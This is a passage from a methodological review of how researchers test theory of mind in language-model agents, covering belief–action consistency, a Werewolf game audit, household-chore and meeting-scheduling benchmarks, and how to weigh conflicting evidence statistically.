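When people played the target, o3 succeeded in 51% of games with the information hidden, compared with 34% for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues conclude that effective persuasion doesn't require explicit reasoning about the target's mind, since rhetoric can also work on people. But human targets may also volunteer what they know and want, which would make them easier to model than the program. The sample was also much smaller. Of 413 games, the researchers excluded 182 because the target's first choice didn't fit their assigned values, and o3 played only 43 of the remaining games with the information hidden.

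### Action–belief consistency

Many studies measure action–belief consistency without intervening. This measure is how often an agent's action matches the one that follows from its stated or supplied belief. It is useful for finding decisions to inspect, but it is a poor guide to how much the belief influences the action.

The agent that can tell its partner about a moved tool should do so whenever the probability *p* that the partner doesn't know is above 1/5. If its reported *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that always tells, whatever it believes, will match this rule 80% of the time. An agent that tells only when *p* is above 1/2 will match it 70% of the time, because it wrongly stays silent between 1/5 and 1/2. The second agent scores lower even though its belief completely determines its action.

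A researcher can separate the two by estimating the agent's own threshold. One way is to fit a curve in which the probability of acting is σ(*α* + *β* logit(*p*)), where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), and σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The agent is equally likely to act or not at

*p*\* = σ(−*α* / *β*)

The slope *β* measures how strongly the action follows the belief, and it is zero for the agent that always tells. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimates thresholds this way and finds that those of weaker models shift when the same decision problem is reworded, even though the models' actions still vary systematically with an underlying degree of belief. Low consistency can therefore mean that an agent applies the wrong threshold to a belief it does use.

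*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proposes a general version of this check for cases where the researcher doesn't know what the agent values. As the agent reports a higher probability for an event, it should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the event occurs. The paper asks for the belief and the action in separate conversations so that neither answer influences the other. The same evidence could still produce both answers without the belief affecting the action, and only an intervention can rule that out.

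### The Werewolf audit

In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 games of Werewolf, a close relative of Mafia, each played by nine copies of a DeepSeek chat model. Three players are werewolves, who know one another and choose a victim each night. The six good players are three villagers, a seer who can check one player each night, a witch who can save or poison someone, and a hunter who can shoot someone after being killed. Everyone votes each day on whom to eliminate.

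The agents don't write their own beliefs. A separate program tracks, for each player, how likely every other player is to hold each role, using only what that player could have seen. After a claim, vote or death, it updates the log-odds of a role:

logit(new probability) = logit(old probability) + *w* × *d* × *c*

Here *w* is the weight of that kind of event, *d* is the direction it points, and *c* is the credibility of its source. If their product is 0.5, a suspicion of 37.5% rises to just under 50%. The researchers chose the weights by hand. In some conditions, the agent's prompt includes a summary of these beliefs, such as its top suspects, with an instruction to treat them as a subjective signal.

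These are beliefs about hidden roles, not about what other players believe, so the audit covers only part of theory of mind.

| Who receives belief summaries | Games | Good side wins | Top suspect is a werewolf | Action matches belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | – | – |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 68.6% | 20.7% |
| Good side only | 150 | 25.3% | 49.3% | 37.0% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 89.9% | 9.2% |
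| Everyone, simpler update rule | 120 | 33.3% | 66.8% | 20.1% |
| Everyone, heavier computing load | 100 | 30.0% | 70.6% | 28.4% |
| Everyone, follow confident beliefs | 80 | 41.2% | 65.3% | 25.0% |
| Everyone, stronger instruction to follow | 80 | 36.2% | 68.8% | 28.0% |

### McNemar's test on the paired games

The main comparison is between the first two rows, which used the same 200 random seeds. This gives 200 pairs of games, one with belief summaries and one without:

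| | Good side wins with summaries | Good side loses with summaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Wins without summaries** | 20 | 21 |
| **Loses without summaries** | 58 | 101 |

The 121 pairs with the same winner in both games don't favour either condition. McNemar's test looks only at the other 79. If the summaries made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, so about 39 or 40 would favour the summaries. In fact, 58 did and 21 didn't. The test statistic is

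χ² = (|58 − 21| − 1)² / (58 + 21) = 36² / 79 = 16.4

The −1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. Without it, the result would be 17.3. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and a value of 16.4 or higher would arise by chance only about once in 20,000 tries.

So luck is very unlikely to explain the difference between these two sets of games, but the size of the difference is less certain. In the games run under a heavier computing load, everyone received the same summaries and there were no model errors, but the good side won only 30.0% of the time. With 100 games, this result is compatible with the original 39.0%, but also with a much smaller benefit.

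### Why the gain may not come from the beliefs

McNemar's test shows that the two conditions differ, but not which part of the condition causes the difference. Gao and colleagues give three reasons for not attributing it to the content of the beliefs.

The agents' actions matched the top recommendation only about 21% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because it combines werewolves and good players. A werewolf's top suspect is usually a teammate, so a werewolf that follows the recommendation will often attack its own side. Werewolves matched it 9.2% of the time when only they had summaries, while good players matched it 37.0% when only they did.

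Gao and colleagues call the 21% a lower bound on how much the agents used the beliefs, since a summary can also narrow an agent's choices or make it speak more cautiously. But some of the matches would have happened anyway. The audit doesn't report how often agents without summaries choose the player the program would have recommended, though the program can track beliefs in those games without showing them to anyone.

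The second reason is that giving summaries only to the werewolves appeared to help the good side more than giving them only to the good side. If the beliefs worked by helping players identify werewolves, the opposite should happen. The 6-point difference between these two conditions is within its margin of error of about 10 points, so the order could be due to chance. Compared with giving no summaries, however, giving them only to the werewolves raised the *good side's* win rate by 10.8 points, slightly more than the margin of about 9. Giving them only to the good side raised its win rate by 4.8 points, within the margin of error. The extra text may simply make the werewolves play worse, but the audit does not test this.

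The third reason is that the control prompt may have handicapped the agents without summaries, because it was designed around beliefs and then had them removed. Gao and colleagues propose two further controls. One is a prompt written without beliefs from the start. If agents with that prompt also won about 39% of games as the good side, the original control prompt had handicapped the agents that used it. The other keeps the belief section but shuffles its contents. If shuffled beliefs helped as much as real ones, the content of the beliefs would not explain the improvement. These tests would need roughly 430 games per condition to distinguish a win rate of 39% from one of 30% (with a 5% error rate and 80% power).

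The witch's use of poison is the best evidence that the summaries improved a specific decision. Without summaries, witches used their poison in 29 of 200 games and hit a good player 22 times. With summaries, they used it in 11 games and hit a good player 4 times. They poisoned seven werewolves in each condition. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had won a game, they would explain less than half of the 37 extra wins.

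### A hit rate inflated by the werewolves

When everyone had summaries, the program's top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time. This doesn't by itself show that the advice was useful to good players, because the figure includes the beliefs of werewolves, who know who their teammates are. The figure was 89.9% in games where only werewolves received summaries and 49.3% in games where only good players did. An even mixture of the two would give about 70%, close to the figure when everyone had summaries.

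Three of the eight other players are werewolves at the start, so a good player who picks one at random has a 37.5% chance of finding a werewolf. The program's advice to the good side was only modestly better than that. On average, the probability it gave for being a werewolf was only 4.3 percentage points higher for real werewolves than for innocent players, so a good player loses little by ignoring its top suspect.

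### Errors, overrides and bluffs

An agent that acts against its supplied belief isn't always making a mistake. Gao and colleagues distinguish harmful errors, justified overrides and deception. A villager makes a harmful error by ignoring strong evidence against a werewolf and voting for someone else. An override is justified when a villager bases its vote on a contradiction in a speech that the program missed. A werewolf may also act against its belief to deceive others, for example by accusing someone it knows to be innocent. The audit records departures from the supplied belief but doesn't classify them at scale, so its consistency rate can't show how many were errors.

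The researchers also tried using a stronger instruction to make agents follow the beliefs more closely, and compared 80 games with it to 80 without it. Consistency rose only from 25.0% to 28.0%, and the good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, well within the margin of error. Gao and colleagues suggest that the instruction failed because the beliefs were often too flat to follow. That is plausible, but the result is weak evidence on whether following the beliefs would help, because the agents followed them only slightly more with the instruction. Having the software cast a random half of the votes for the top suspect would test this directly.

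### Adding a belief module

Developers often try the simpler intervention of instructing agents to write down what others will do before acting. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) tested this in a simulated city where three agents deliver food, medicine and security to districts that use up supplies every turn. A district's health starts at 100 and falls when the district runs short of supplies. Depending on the condition, each agent's answers included a section on the other agents' likely plans, a section on its own view of the situation, both, or neither. A logic program checked these views of the situation for contradictions and gave the agents up to three attempts to fix any.

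The effects differed between the five models, all from 2024 or earlier:

- GPT-4o kept the districts healthy in all four conditions, which left little room for improvement.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo did better with both sections than with neither.
- Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the section on other agents, and got worse when the section on its own view was added.
- GPT-4o-mini fluctuated.

Kostka and Chudziak attribute the losses to cognitive load, meaning that the extra reasoning overwhelmed weaker models. They didn't test this explanation, and they ran no significance tests, so some of the differences may be noise. They also didn't supply any correct beliefs. An agent that acted on a wrong written prediction would do worse because its belief changed its behaviour, so a loss doesn't show whether an agent ignored its beliefs or relied on wrong ones.

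The household experiment of Szlatincsán and colleagues gives some evidence that agents rely on bad predictions. An agent that wrongly expects its partner to fetch a cup, for example, may leave the cup where it is. Requiring agents to predict their partner's next action lowered DeepSeek V3.2's task success by 7.1 points when they had no information about the partner, but by only 2.4 points when they could see the partner and share knowledge of objects. Between these two conditions, the robot's accuracy in predicting the type of action rose from 27.9% to 49.0%. Gemini's results fit this pattern only loosely, and those of the two Llama models didn't fit it at all. The instruction to predict also made the prompt longer and came with a list of the partner's possible actions, either of which could have contributed to the losses.

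Agents can also coordinate badly because both reason about each other in the same way. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) describes repeated games in which two agents, who remember only the previous round, have to coordinate their choices. After a failure, each agent expected the other to switch, so both kept their own choice and failed again. Their beliefs did guide their actions, but agents that ignored their partners and switched at random would sometimes have succeeded.

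## A full evaluation worked through: household chores and meeting scheduling

In a study published in October 2026, Yin and colleagues tested six models on household chores and meeting scheduling, using task outcomes, belief questions and supplied beliefs. Three of the models are open Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The others are Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that nearly matches OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*.

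### Five targets

The study scores world, access, belief, decision and execution separately. The table applies all five to C in the calendar example, where B can no longer make 14:00, C can no longer make 15:00, and each has told only A.

| Target | Question | Right answer for C |
|---|---|---|
| World | Which times really work for everyone? | 16:00 |
| Access | What has C seen or received? | The group chat and C's own change |
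| Belief | Which times does C think are open? | 14:00 and 16:00 |
| Decision | What is the earliest time C would propose? | 14:00 |
| Execution | What happens if the group tries 14:00? | It fails, because B is busy |

The right proposals are 16:00 for A, 15:00 for B and 14:00 for C, but 16:00 is the only time that works. A model that answers 16:00 for all three is wrong about B and C, while one that gets all three right has written two proposals that would fail. Yin and colleagues therefore check each plan against both the person's beliefs and the real calendars.

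Each question goes to the model in a new conversation, so its context doesn't include the other questions or its answers to them. A mistake about which messages C received therefore can't cause a second mistake about C's proposal, and a belief question can't prompt the model to consider C before it plans.

Scoring the targets separately also reveals weaknesses that an average can hide. Saxena and colleagues give the example of Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall score of 51.5% on *SimpleToM* combines near-perfect recognition of what characters know with poor predictions of what they will do.

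### Reference beliefs in a house

In the household chores, software works out each person's beliefs from a log of who was where. After every step, each person sees the room they are in and anything people there are holding, but not the contents of closed containers.

In a short example from one of the study's prompts, Alice and Bob are in a library with a book on a shelf. Alice goes to the study, and Bob brings the book there, so she sees him holding it. After she returns to the library, Bob puts the book on a bench in the study. Alice's reference belief is that Bob is still carrying the book.

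The access answer for Alice lists every place where she has had evidence of the book, including places where she no longer thinks it is, so the correct list is "shelf" and "carried by Bob". A list with one place missing gets no credit, which helps explain how Qwen-9B could score 24.2% on access and 60.3% on the beliefs that depend on it. The two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that the model knew people's beliefs without knowing what they had seen.

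### Questions about the chores

The chores come from *Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023), in which two agents have 250 steps to finish a job such as washing the dishes or setting the table. Each job has three to five parts, and sending a message uses a step.

In the new version, the tested model coordinates Alice and Bob. It reads a full account of what has happened, including events that one or both of them missed. Yin and colleagues prepared 43 set-ups in seven houses and chose 218 moments to ask questions, such as just after someone first picks up an object or receives a message. The table gives accuracy in percent.

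| Model | World | Access | Belief | Choice | Belief, evidence supplied | Choice, beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 93.1 | 33.8 | 49.3 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-9B | 88.6 | 24.2 | 60.3 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 99.1 |
| Qwen-27B | 96.3 | 42.3 | 62.8 | 82.1 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 86.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
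| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.0 | 86.5 | 94.7 | 83.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |

All six models correctly tracked where things really were, so their errors about beliefs were not failures to follow the story. Claude's main error was giving a location when the person didn't know where the object was and the right answer was "unknown", which accounted for 598 of its 821 wrong belief entries. It also tended to change beliefs that should have stayed the same. Claude was wrong 35.7% of the time when a person had learned nothing new, compared with 7.6% when the person had received news that changed the belief. GPT-6.1 Sol showed the opposite pattern, with error rates of 4.4% and 15.9% in the same two cases.

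The last column is weaker evidence that models can act on beliefs than it appears, because the question is very easy. The question gives a person, an object and a destination, and the model must say where that person would fetch the object from. The answer is where the person believes the object is, which is already in the supplied beliefs. The model only has to read the right entry and ignore the object's true location, which is also in the prompt.

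Without that help, a right choice reveals little about whether the model's other beliefs are right. Qwen-4B chose correctly at 145 of the 218 moments, but its separate belief answer contained at least one mistake every time. This is not very surprising, because a belief answer has about 13 entries and the model gets half of them right, so it would almost never get all 13 right. The choice depends on only one of those entries, so comparing each choice with that entry would be more useful.

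Gemini answered the belief question entirely correctly at 203 moments, but at 26 of those it named the wrong place when asked about a choice. It got the same fact right in one conversation and wrong in another, so either the wording of the question affected the answer or the model is inconsistent from one sample to the next.

### Finishing the chores

To test execution, Yin and colleagues let the models run the household. A model could assign someone to move an object, have one person message the other, or send someone to explore. It could make at most 20 decisions. The table shows how many of 40 set-ups each model finished.

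| Model | Without help | With correct beliefs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen-9B | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen-27B | 22 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 39 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 40 |

Qwen-9B answered 216 of the 218 easy questions correctly but finished only one task. In 35 of its 40 runs with beliefs supplied, it never assigned anyone to do anything, and over all 40 it issued 1,712 orders to explore. It failed because it kept exploring instead of assigning work, so its result provides very little evidence about whether it could use a belief in an assignment. Qwen-4B's score of 8 out of 40 likewise shows that answering a question about a ready-made assignment is much easier than deciding which assignments to make.

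The improvement for Qwen-27B is the best sign that missing beliefs were holding a model back. However, each set-up ran only once per condition, whereas Juneja and colleagues ran each of their tasks three times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. Over 500 tasks, the standard deviation was more than 1.5 percentage points in some configurations, even with the models' randomness setting at zero. If the chores vary as much, the standard deviation for 40 tasks would be about 5 points, or two tasks, so Claude's drop from 38 to 37 could easily be chance.

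Qwen-27B's gain of eight tasks is larger than that, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many failures supplying beliefs fixed and how many new ones it caused, which the totals don't show. If it fixed eight and caused none, a difference this lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it fixed eleven and caused three, the result would just miss the usual 5% threshold for significance.

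Moving an object also changes what people know, because the route determines who sees it on the way. In 35 set-ups, the models directed someone to carry an object and then reported everyone's beliefs. When the software supplied the route, every delivery succeeded, but the Qwen models never got a complete set of beliefs right. Claude got 25 of the 35 sets right after choosing its own routes and none after following supplied ones. Different routes lead to different encounters, which may have made some sets harder. Gemini got every set right in both conditions, so the account contained enough information to work out the beliefs.

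### What three simple scripts achieved

Yin and colleagues also ran three fixed scripts, which involve no language model, on all 43 set-ups.

| Script | Set-ups finished | Parts finished | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from what each person believes | 42 of 43 | 189 of 190 | 4,710 |
| Starts from where things really are | 13 of 43 | 122 of 190 | 4,525 |
| Starts by exploring | 39 of 43 | 186 of 190 | 5,369 |

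The second row suggests that a coordinator who ignores beliefs will usually fail. This is partly because the rules require an assignment to name the place where the person already thinks the object is. In a real kitchen, Bob would learn where the plate is from hearing "fetch the plate from the cupboard", but here he learns nothing from the instruction, so the coordinator first has to arrange for him to find out where the plate is.

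The third row makes it hard to treat a finished task as evidence of theory of mind. Once people have looked around, their beliefs mostly match the facts, so the coordinator no longer needs to track the difference. The exploring script finished 39 of the 43 set-ups by sending people to look. On the same set-ups, without supplied beliefs, Gemini finished 39 and Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol finished 40 each. These three models may have tracked what Alice and Bob believed, but their success rates would look much the same if they had just sent people to look. Claude scored 71.2% on the belief questions, which makes it plausible that Claude succeeded without tracking beliefs.

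The script that explored used 14% more steps than the one that started from beliefs, and the difference would be larger without the preparation steps that all three scripts shared. But it still needed only about 125 steps per set-up on average, half the number allowed. A tighter limit would make unnecessary exploration fail more often. Reporting how many steps each model used would also help, since a model that correctly infers what people believe can skip many searches.

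### Feasible and optimal schedules

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao et al., 2026) introduced the original scheduling tasks to study negotiation. Five agents each see only their own calendar and must place five meetings, each with three participants, in sixteen slots. Some slots are free, some hold a commitment that can't move, and others hold one that can move at a cost. In the tasks with varied costs, the agents see this cost as 1, 10 or 100. A solver that sees every calendar finds the lowest-cost schedule, and comparing the agents' schedule with it shows avoidable costs that a completion rate would miss. In the tasks with varied costs, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.4 Mini both placed about 77% of their meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini's avoidable cost was six times as high.

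Yin and colleagues removed the negotiation. A single model reads all five calendars and two late changes, each making a movable commitment immovable. It then writes the complete schedule each of the five people would propose. Everyone hears about both changes in the public version, but in the private version only the person affected and one go-between hear about each.

A schedule is feasible if it puts no meeting on top of a participant's immovable commitment and gives each meeting its own slot. (Any two meetings share at least one participant, so they can't overlap.) It is optimal if no feasible schedule costs less. The study's prompt illustrates the difference with three meetings:

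| Meeting | Slot 0 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 |

X and Y would each have no penalty in slot 0. Putting X in slot 0, Y in slot 1 and Z in slot 2 is feasible and has a total penalty of 5. Swapping X and Y reduces the total to 1, which is optimal.

For a person *a*, the solver minimizes

Σ *c*_a(*m*, *s*) *z*_ms

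over all meetings *m* and slots *s*. Here *z*_ms is 1 if meeting *m* goes in slot *s* and 0 otherwise, and *c*_a(*m*, *s*) is what *a* believes that placement would cost. Beliefs enter only through *c*_a. Someone who hasn't heard that a commitment has become immovable still sees a price for moving it, and may sensibly build a schedule around a slot that is no longer available.

### Right beliefs, wrong schedules

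In 91 stories that all six models completed, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly reconstructed the beliefs of all 455 people, but only 309 of its 455 schedules were optimal. Qwen-27B correctly reconstructed the beliefs of fewer people (440) but produced more optimal schedules (400). Qwen-9B produced more optimal schedules (227) than complete sets of correct beliefs (66).

Supplying the correct beliefs helps show where Claude goes wrong. The table gives the number of optimal schedules out of 335, from 67 stories that every model completed in all three conditions.

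| Model | Story only | Beliefs supplied in words | Beliefs supplied in symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 44 | 107 | 141 |
| Qwen-9B | 182 | 177 | 179 |
| Qwen-27B | 299 | 280 | 302 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 232 | 259 | 283 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 335 | 335 | 335 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 271 | 261 | 283 |

Claude missed the optimum 103 times when it was given only the story and 76 times when it was given the beliefs in words. Most of its failures therefore came from difficulty with the scheduling problem itself, which doesn't involve reasoning about other minds. Of the 76 misses with the beliefs given, 43 were schedules that were feasible but not optimal.

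Giving Qwen-9B the beliefs in words barely changed its number of optimal schedules, because two changes cancelled out. Its feasible schedules rose from 192 to 237, so it respected people's known commitments more often, but more of them were too expensive (60, up from 10). A researcher who counted only optimal schedules would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the beliefs.

One published case shows that a model's schedules may not match the beliefs it reports. B has a commitment in slot 8 that could be moved at a cost of 1. B then learns that it can't be moved and tells only D. When Qwen-27B reported everyone's beliefs, it wrongly reported that A, C and E knew this too. When it wrote schedules in a separate conversation, it failed to apply the news even to B. It gave A, B, C and E the same schedule, with one of B's meetings in slot 8. At a cost of 14, this schedule is optimal for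 A, C and E, who haven't heard the news, but impossible for B, who has. D's schedule avoided slot 8 but cost 22. Using the others' schedule with that one meeting moved to slot 4 would have cost 15, the lowest possible under D's beliefs.

The model therefore wrote an impossible schedule for B, even though it had got B's beliefs entirely right. Its schedules for the three people whose beliefs it had got wrong were optimal, so anyone who read only those would have overestimated how well it understood who knew what.

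### Single entries and complete states

In that case, the model got 397 of 400 belief entries right, or 99.25%. It got the complete state right for only two of the five people, because a complete state requires all 80 of a person's entries to be correct. A model with a 99% chance of getting each entry right, independently of the others, would get about 45% of complete states right.

The program that treats everyone as knowing the true calendars scores much lower on the stricter measure. In the private version, it gets 98.5% of entries right but only 20.0% of complete states. It is right only about the go-between's complete state, because the go-between has heard about both changes and each of the other four people has missed at least one.

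Scoring complete states can also be too strict, because an error in an unimportant slot counts as much as missing the point of the story. Scoring the stale entries separately avoids both problems.

### The nineteen critical cases

Schedules have the same weakness as belief entries. In 466 of the 485 cases that Yin and colleagues checked, the best schedule for the true calendars was also optimal under the person's own beliefs, so a model that planned perfectly from the true calendars and ignored everyone's beliefs would score 96.1%. Only the other 19 cases are belief-critical, because the person believes a better schedule is possible than the true calendars allow. The table shows results for the two groups separately, in the condition where models saw only the story.

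| Model | Optimal in the 466 ordinary cases | Optimal in the 19 critical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 13.7% | 0 |
| Qwen-9B | 54.1% | 0 |
| Qwen-27B | 89.5% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.2% | 10 |

Gemini's perfect score is good evidence that it planned from each person's point of view. Qwen-4B's zero is weak evidence, because that model rarely found an optimal schedule anywhere. Qwen-9B, which also scored zero, probably planned from the true calendars. The 19 cases come from only six scheduling tasks, so they are not 19 independent tests. But even if each task counted as a single case, a model with a 54% success rate would fail all six only about 1% of the time. Six tasks are too few to rank the models in between.

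Critical cases are rare partly because late changes only close slots. Someone who misses a change thinks more is possible than really is, so the best schedule for the true calendars always remains feasible under that person's beliefs. At worst, those beliefs allow a better schedule, and often they don't. Cancelled appointments would have the opposite effect. If C's immovable commitment were cancelled and only A heard about it, a schedule that used the open slot would seem impossible to everyone except A and C. Adding cancellations would give the test many more cases in which a schedule copied from the true calendars is infeasible under someone's beliefs.

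In five of the 29 tasks that all models completed in both versions, GPT-6.1 Sol went from five optimal schedules with public messages to none with private messages. Qwen-9B did so in seven. These losses may come from the extra calculation as well as from confusion about who knows what. When messages are public, everyone has the same beliefs, so a model can solve one problem and copy the answer, whereas private messages can require four different solutions.

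### Unequal settings and missing answers

Comparing the Qwen models with the other three is unfair to Qwen. The Qwen models ran with thinking turned off and could write at most 4,096 tokens for the chores and 12,288 for the scheduling tasks, while the others used medium reasoning and could write 32,768. Turning thinking off was a choice, since Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) describes the 4B and 9B models as able to run with or without it. The handicap was probably greater in the chores, where the published prompt asked for answers without explanation, than in the scheduling tasks, where every model had to write out its calculations before answering.

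It isn't clear how much thinking would have helped with beliefs. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, found that thinking lowered the score of an earlier model, Qwen3-8B, from 55.8% to 48.1% on stories with deeply nested beliefs. It raised the model's score from 67.4% to 72.9% on *ToMBench*, which covers a wider range of mental states. On the nested stories, OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest effort setting and 69.3% at its highest.

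Some of these losses may come from truncated answers. Gong and colleagues generally capped answers at 2,048 tokens, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where that cap would fall. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, found that reasoning models handled altered stories of the kind Ullman used better. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably, not to a new way of thinking about minds.

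Unfinished answers also affect the scheduling results, because Yin and colleagues left them out of the scores instead of counting them as wrong. Qwen-9B finished only 109 of its 180 answers when it had to plan from the story alone. Its score of 52.0% covers only the stories that all six models finished. If every unfinished answer counted as a failure, Qwen-9B would have 281 optimal schedules out of 900, or 31%.

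The exclusions also made the shared set of stories easier. GPT-6.1 Sol, which finished everything, found the optimal schedule in 81.0% of the shared cases and 66.5% of the rest. The number of cases varies between comparisons because each uses only the stories that every model finished in the relevant conditions. Planning from the story alone, Claude succeeded on 67.9% of 455 schedules, 68.9% of 485 or 69.3% of 335, depending on the comparison, and on 64.7% of all 900.

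## Interpreting agreement and conflict in the evidence

Outcomes, belief probes and traces can support different conclusions about the same decision. The table lists the main patterns in the calendar example, where C hasn't heard that 14:00 no longer works for B.

| Outcome | Belief probe | Trace | Likeliest explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Right | A tells C the news and doesn't repeat it to B | A tracked C's belief, or followed a rule that fits this case | Let C hear the news from B, and see whether A stays silent |
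| Success | Right | Nothing about C | A used the belief without writing it down, or formed it only when asked | Supply a wrong belief about C, and see whether A acts differently |
| Success | Wrong | A sends all news to everyone | Habit, luck, an easy task or a helpful partner | Limit messages, and compare A with a script that has the same habit |
| Failure | Right | A's notes describe C's belief correctly | Poor planning or execution, or a belief that came too late | Supply the correct belief before the decision |
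| Failure | Right | Nothing about C | A considered C only when asked | Ask about C before the decision, without giving the answer |
| Failure | Wrong | A plans around a mistaken view of C | A misjudged what C had seen | Supply the list of messages that C received |
| Failure | Wrong | Empty or broken-off answers | A length limit or a software fault | Raise the limit, and ask something that isn't about beliefs |

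Success with wrong beliefs is the easiest pattern to overlook, because people rarely investigate a success. In Yin and colleagues' household chores, a script that only sent people exploring finished nearly every task. Llama-2 showed the opposite pattern in Rock, Paper, Scissors, where it predicted its opponent but still played almost at random. In the Werewolf audit, the good side won more often with belief summaries, even though the agents seldom followed them.

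A single conflict between a probe and an action may be due to chance. If a model gets each right 90% of the time and its errors on the two are independent, they will conflict in 18% of cases (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Researchers should therefore repeat a decision several times before trying to explain a conflict.

### Profiles and averages

Suppose agent X answers 90% of belief probes correctly and completes 30% of its tasks, while agent Y answers 30% of the probes correctly and completes 90% of its tasks. Both average 60%, but they have different problems. X may plan badly or fail to notice when a belief matters, and Y may have found a way to succeed without tracking anyone's beliefs. The average also depends on the mix of tests. Doubling the number of probes would raise X's average to 70% and lower Y's to 50%.

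Separate percentages for belief probes and tasks don't show how often an agent passes both in the same case. An agent that scores 60% on each may pass both in anywhere from 20% to 60% of cases. At 60%, it succeeds at the task exactly when it correctly answers the question about its partner's belief. At 20%, it succeeds at every task where its answer is wrong and only a third of those where its answer is right. A useful profile therefore includes how often the agent passed both tests, only the probe, only the task, or neither.

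### Weighing evidence by likelihood

The strength of a result depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation than under another. In a matched pair of items, only the partner's knowledge changes. Suppose a belief tracker gets each item right with probability 0.9 and a guesser with probability 0.5. The tracker gets both right with probability 0.9² = 0.81 and the guesser with probability 0.5² = 0.25, so a correct pair favours tracking by about 3.2 to 1. The probability of at least one mistake is 0.19 for the tracker and 0.75 for the guesser, so a pair with a mistake favours guessing by about 3.9 to 1.

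A researcher multiplies their starting odds by these ratios. Someone who gave tracking a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) would raise this to 45% after one correct pair and 72% after two.

If the pairs are independent, ten correct ones favour tracking by more than 100,000 to 1. But pairs often share a story template, which can reverse the result. Suppose the guesser has a 50% chance of finding a shortcut that solves every pair in the template, such as telling whoever is out of the room. It then gets all ten right with probability 0.5. A tracker with an independent 10% chance of error on each of the 20 items gets them all right with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The perfect score now favours the shortcut by about 4 to 1.

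The tracker's errors may depend on one another too. If it has a 90% chance of understanding the template and then makes no mistakes, ten correct pairs favour tracking by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1, the same as for a single item. More pairs from one template can therefore add very little evidence, and a researcher learns more by writing new templates in which the old shortcuts fail.

Different kinds of evidence can depend on one another in the same way. If A writes a note about C and later rereads the note to answer a probe, the note and the answer count as one piece of evidence.

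### Bringing about beliefs by action

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on whether questions and actions agree. Its test, NCP-ExploreToM (NCP stands for non-conversational planning), reverses the Sally–Anne story. The player receives a list of beliefs that characters should end up with and has to bring them about by moving people and objects.

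In one example, Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, but she is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in the reception. The player can create this situation by taking Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending Olivia to the cafeteria, and then moving the laptop to the reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still thinks the laptop is in the break room.

The 600 tasks place 120 goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Each goal combines up to three simpler ones, and some goals concern second-order beliefs. In 440 of the tasks, at least one character has to end up with a false belief. Six models attempted every task. Forty people did 15 tasks each, so each task had one human attempt.

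Every task also has a question version for the models. They read a story in which the goal comes true and answer a question about each part of it, such as where Olivia thinks the laptop is. They pass only if every answer is right. The table shows the results for the 440 false-belief tasks.

| Model | Passed both | Questions only | Actions only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 276 | 62 | 74 | 28 |
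| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 183 | 172 | 26 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 134 | 222 | 26 | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 132 | 238 | 16 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 44 | 1 | 395 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 32 | 0 | 408 |

GPT-5 passed 79.5% of the action versions, compared with 54.8% for people and 47.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it passed fewer question versions than any of the other three strong models. These four models rank in exactly the opposite order on questions and actions, so choosing the agent with the best answers would have meant choosing Gemini, the worst of the four at acting.

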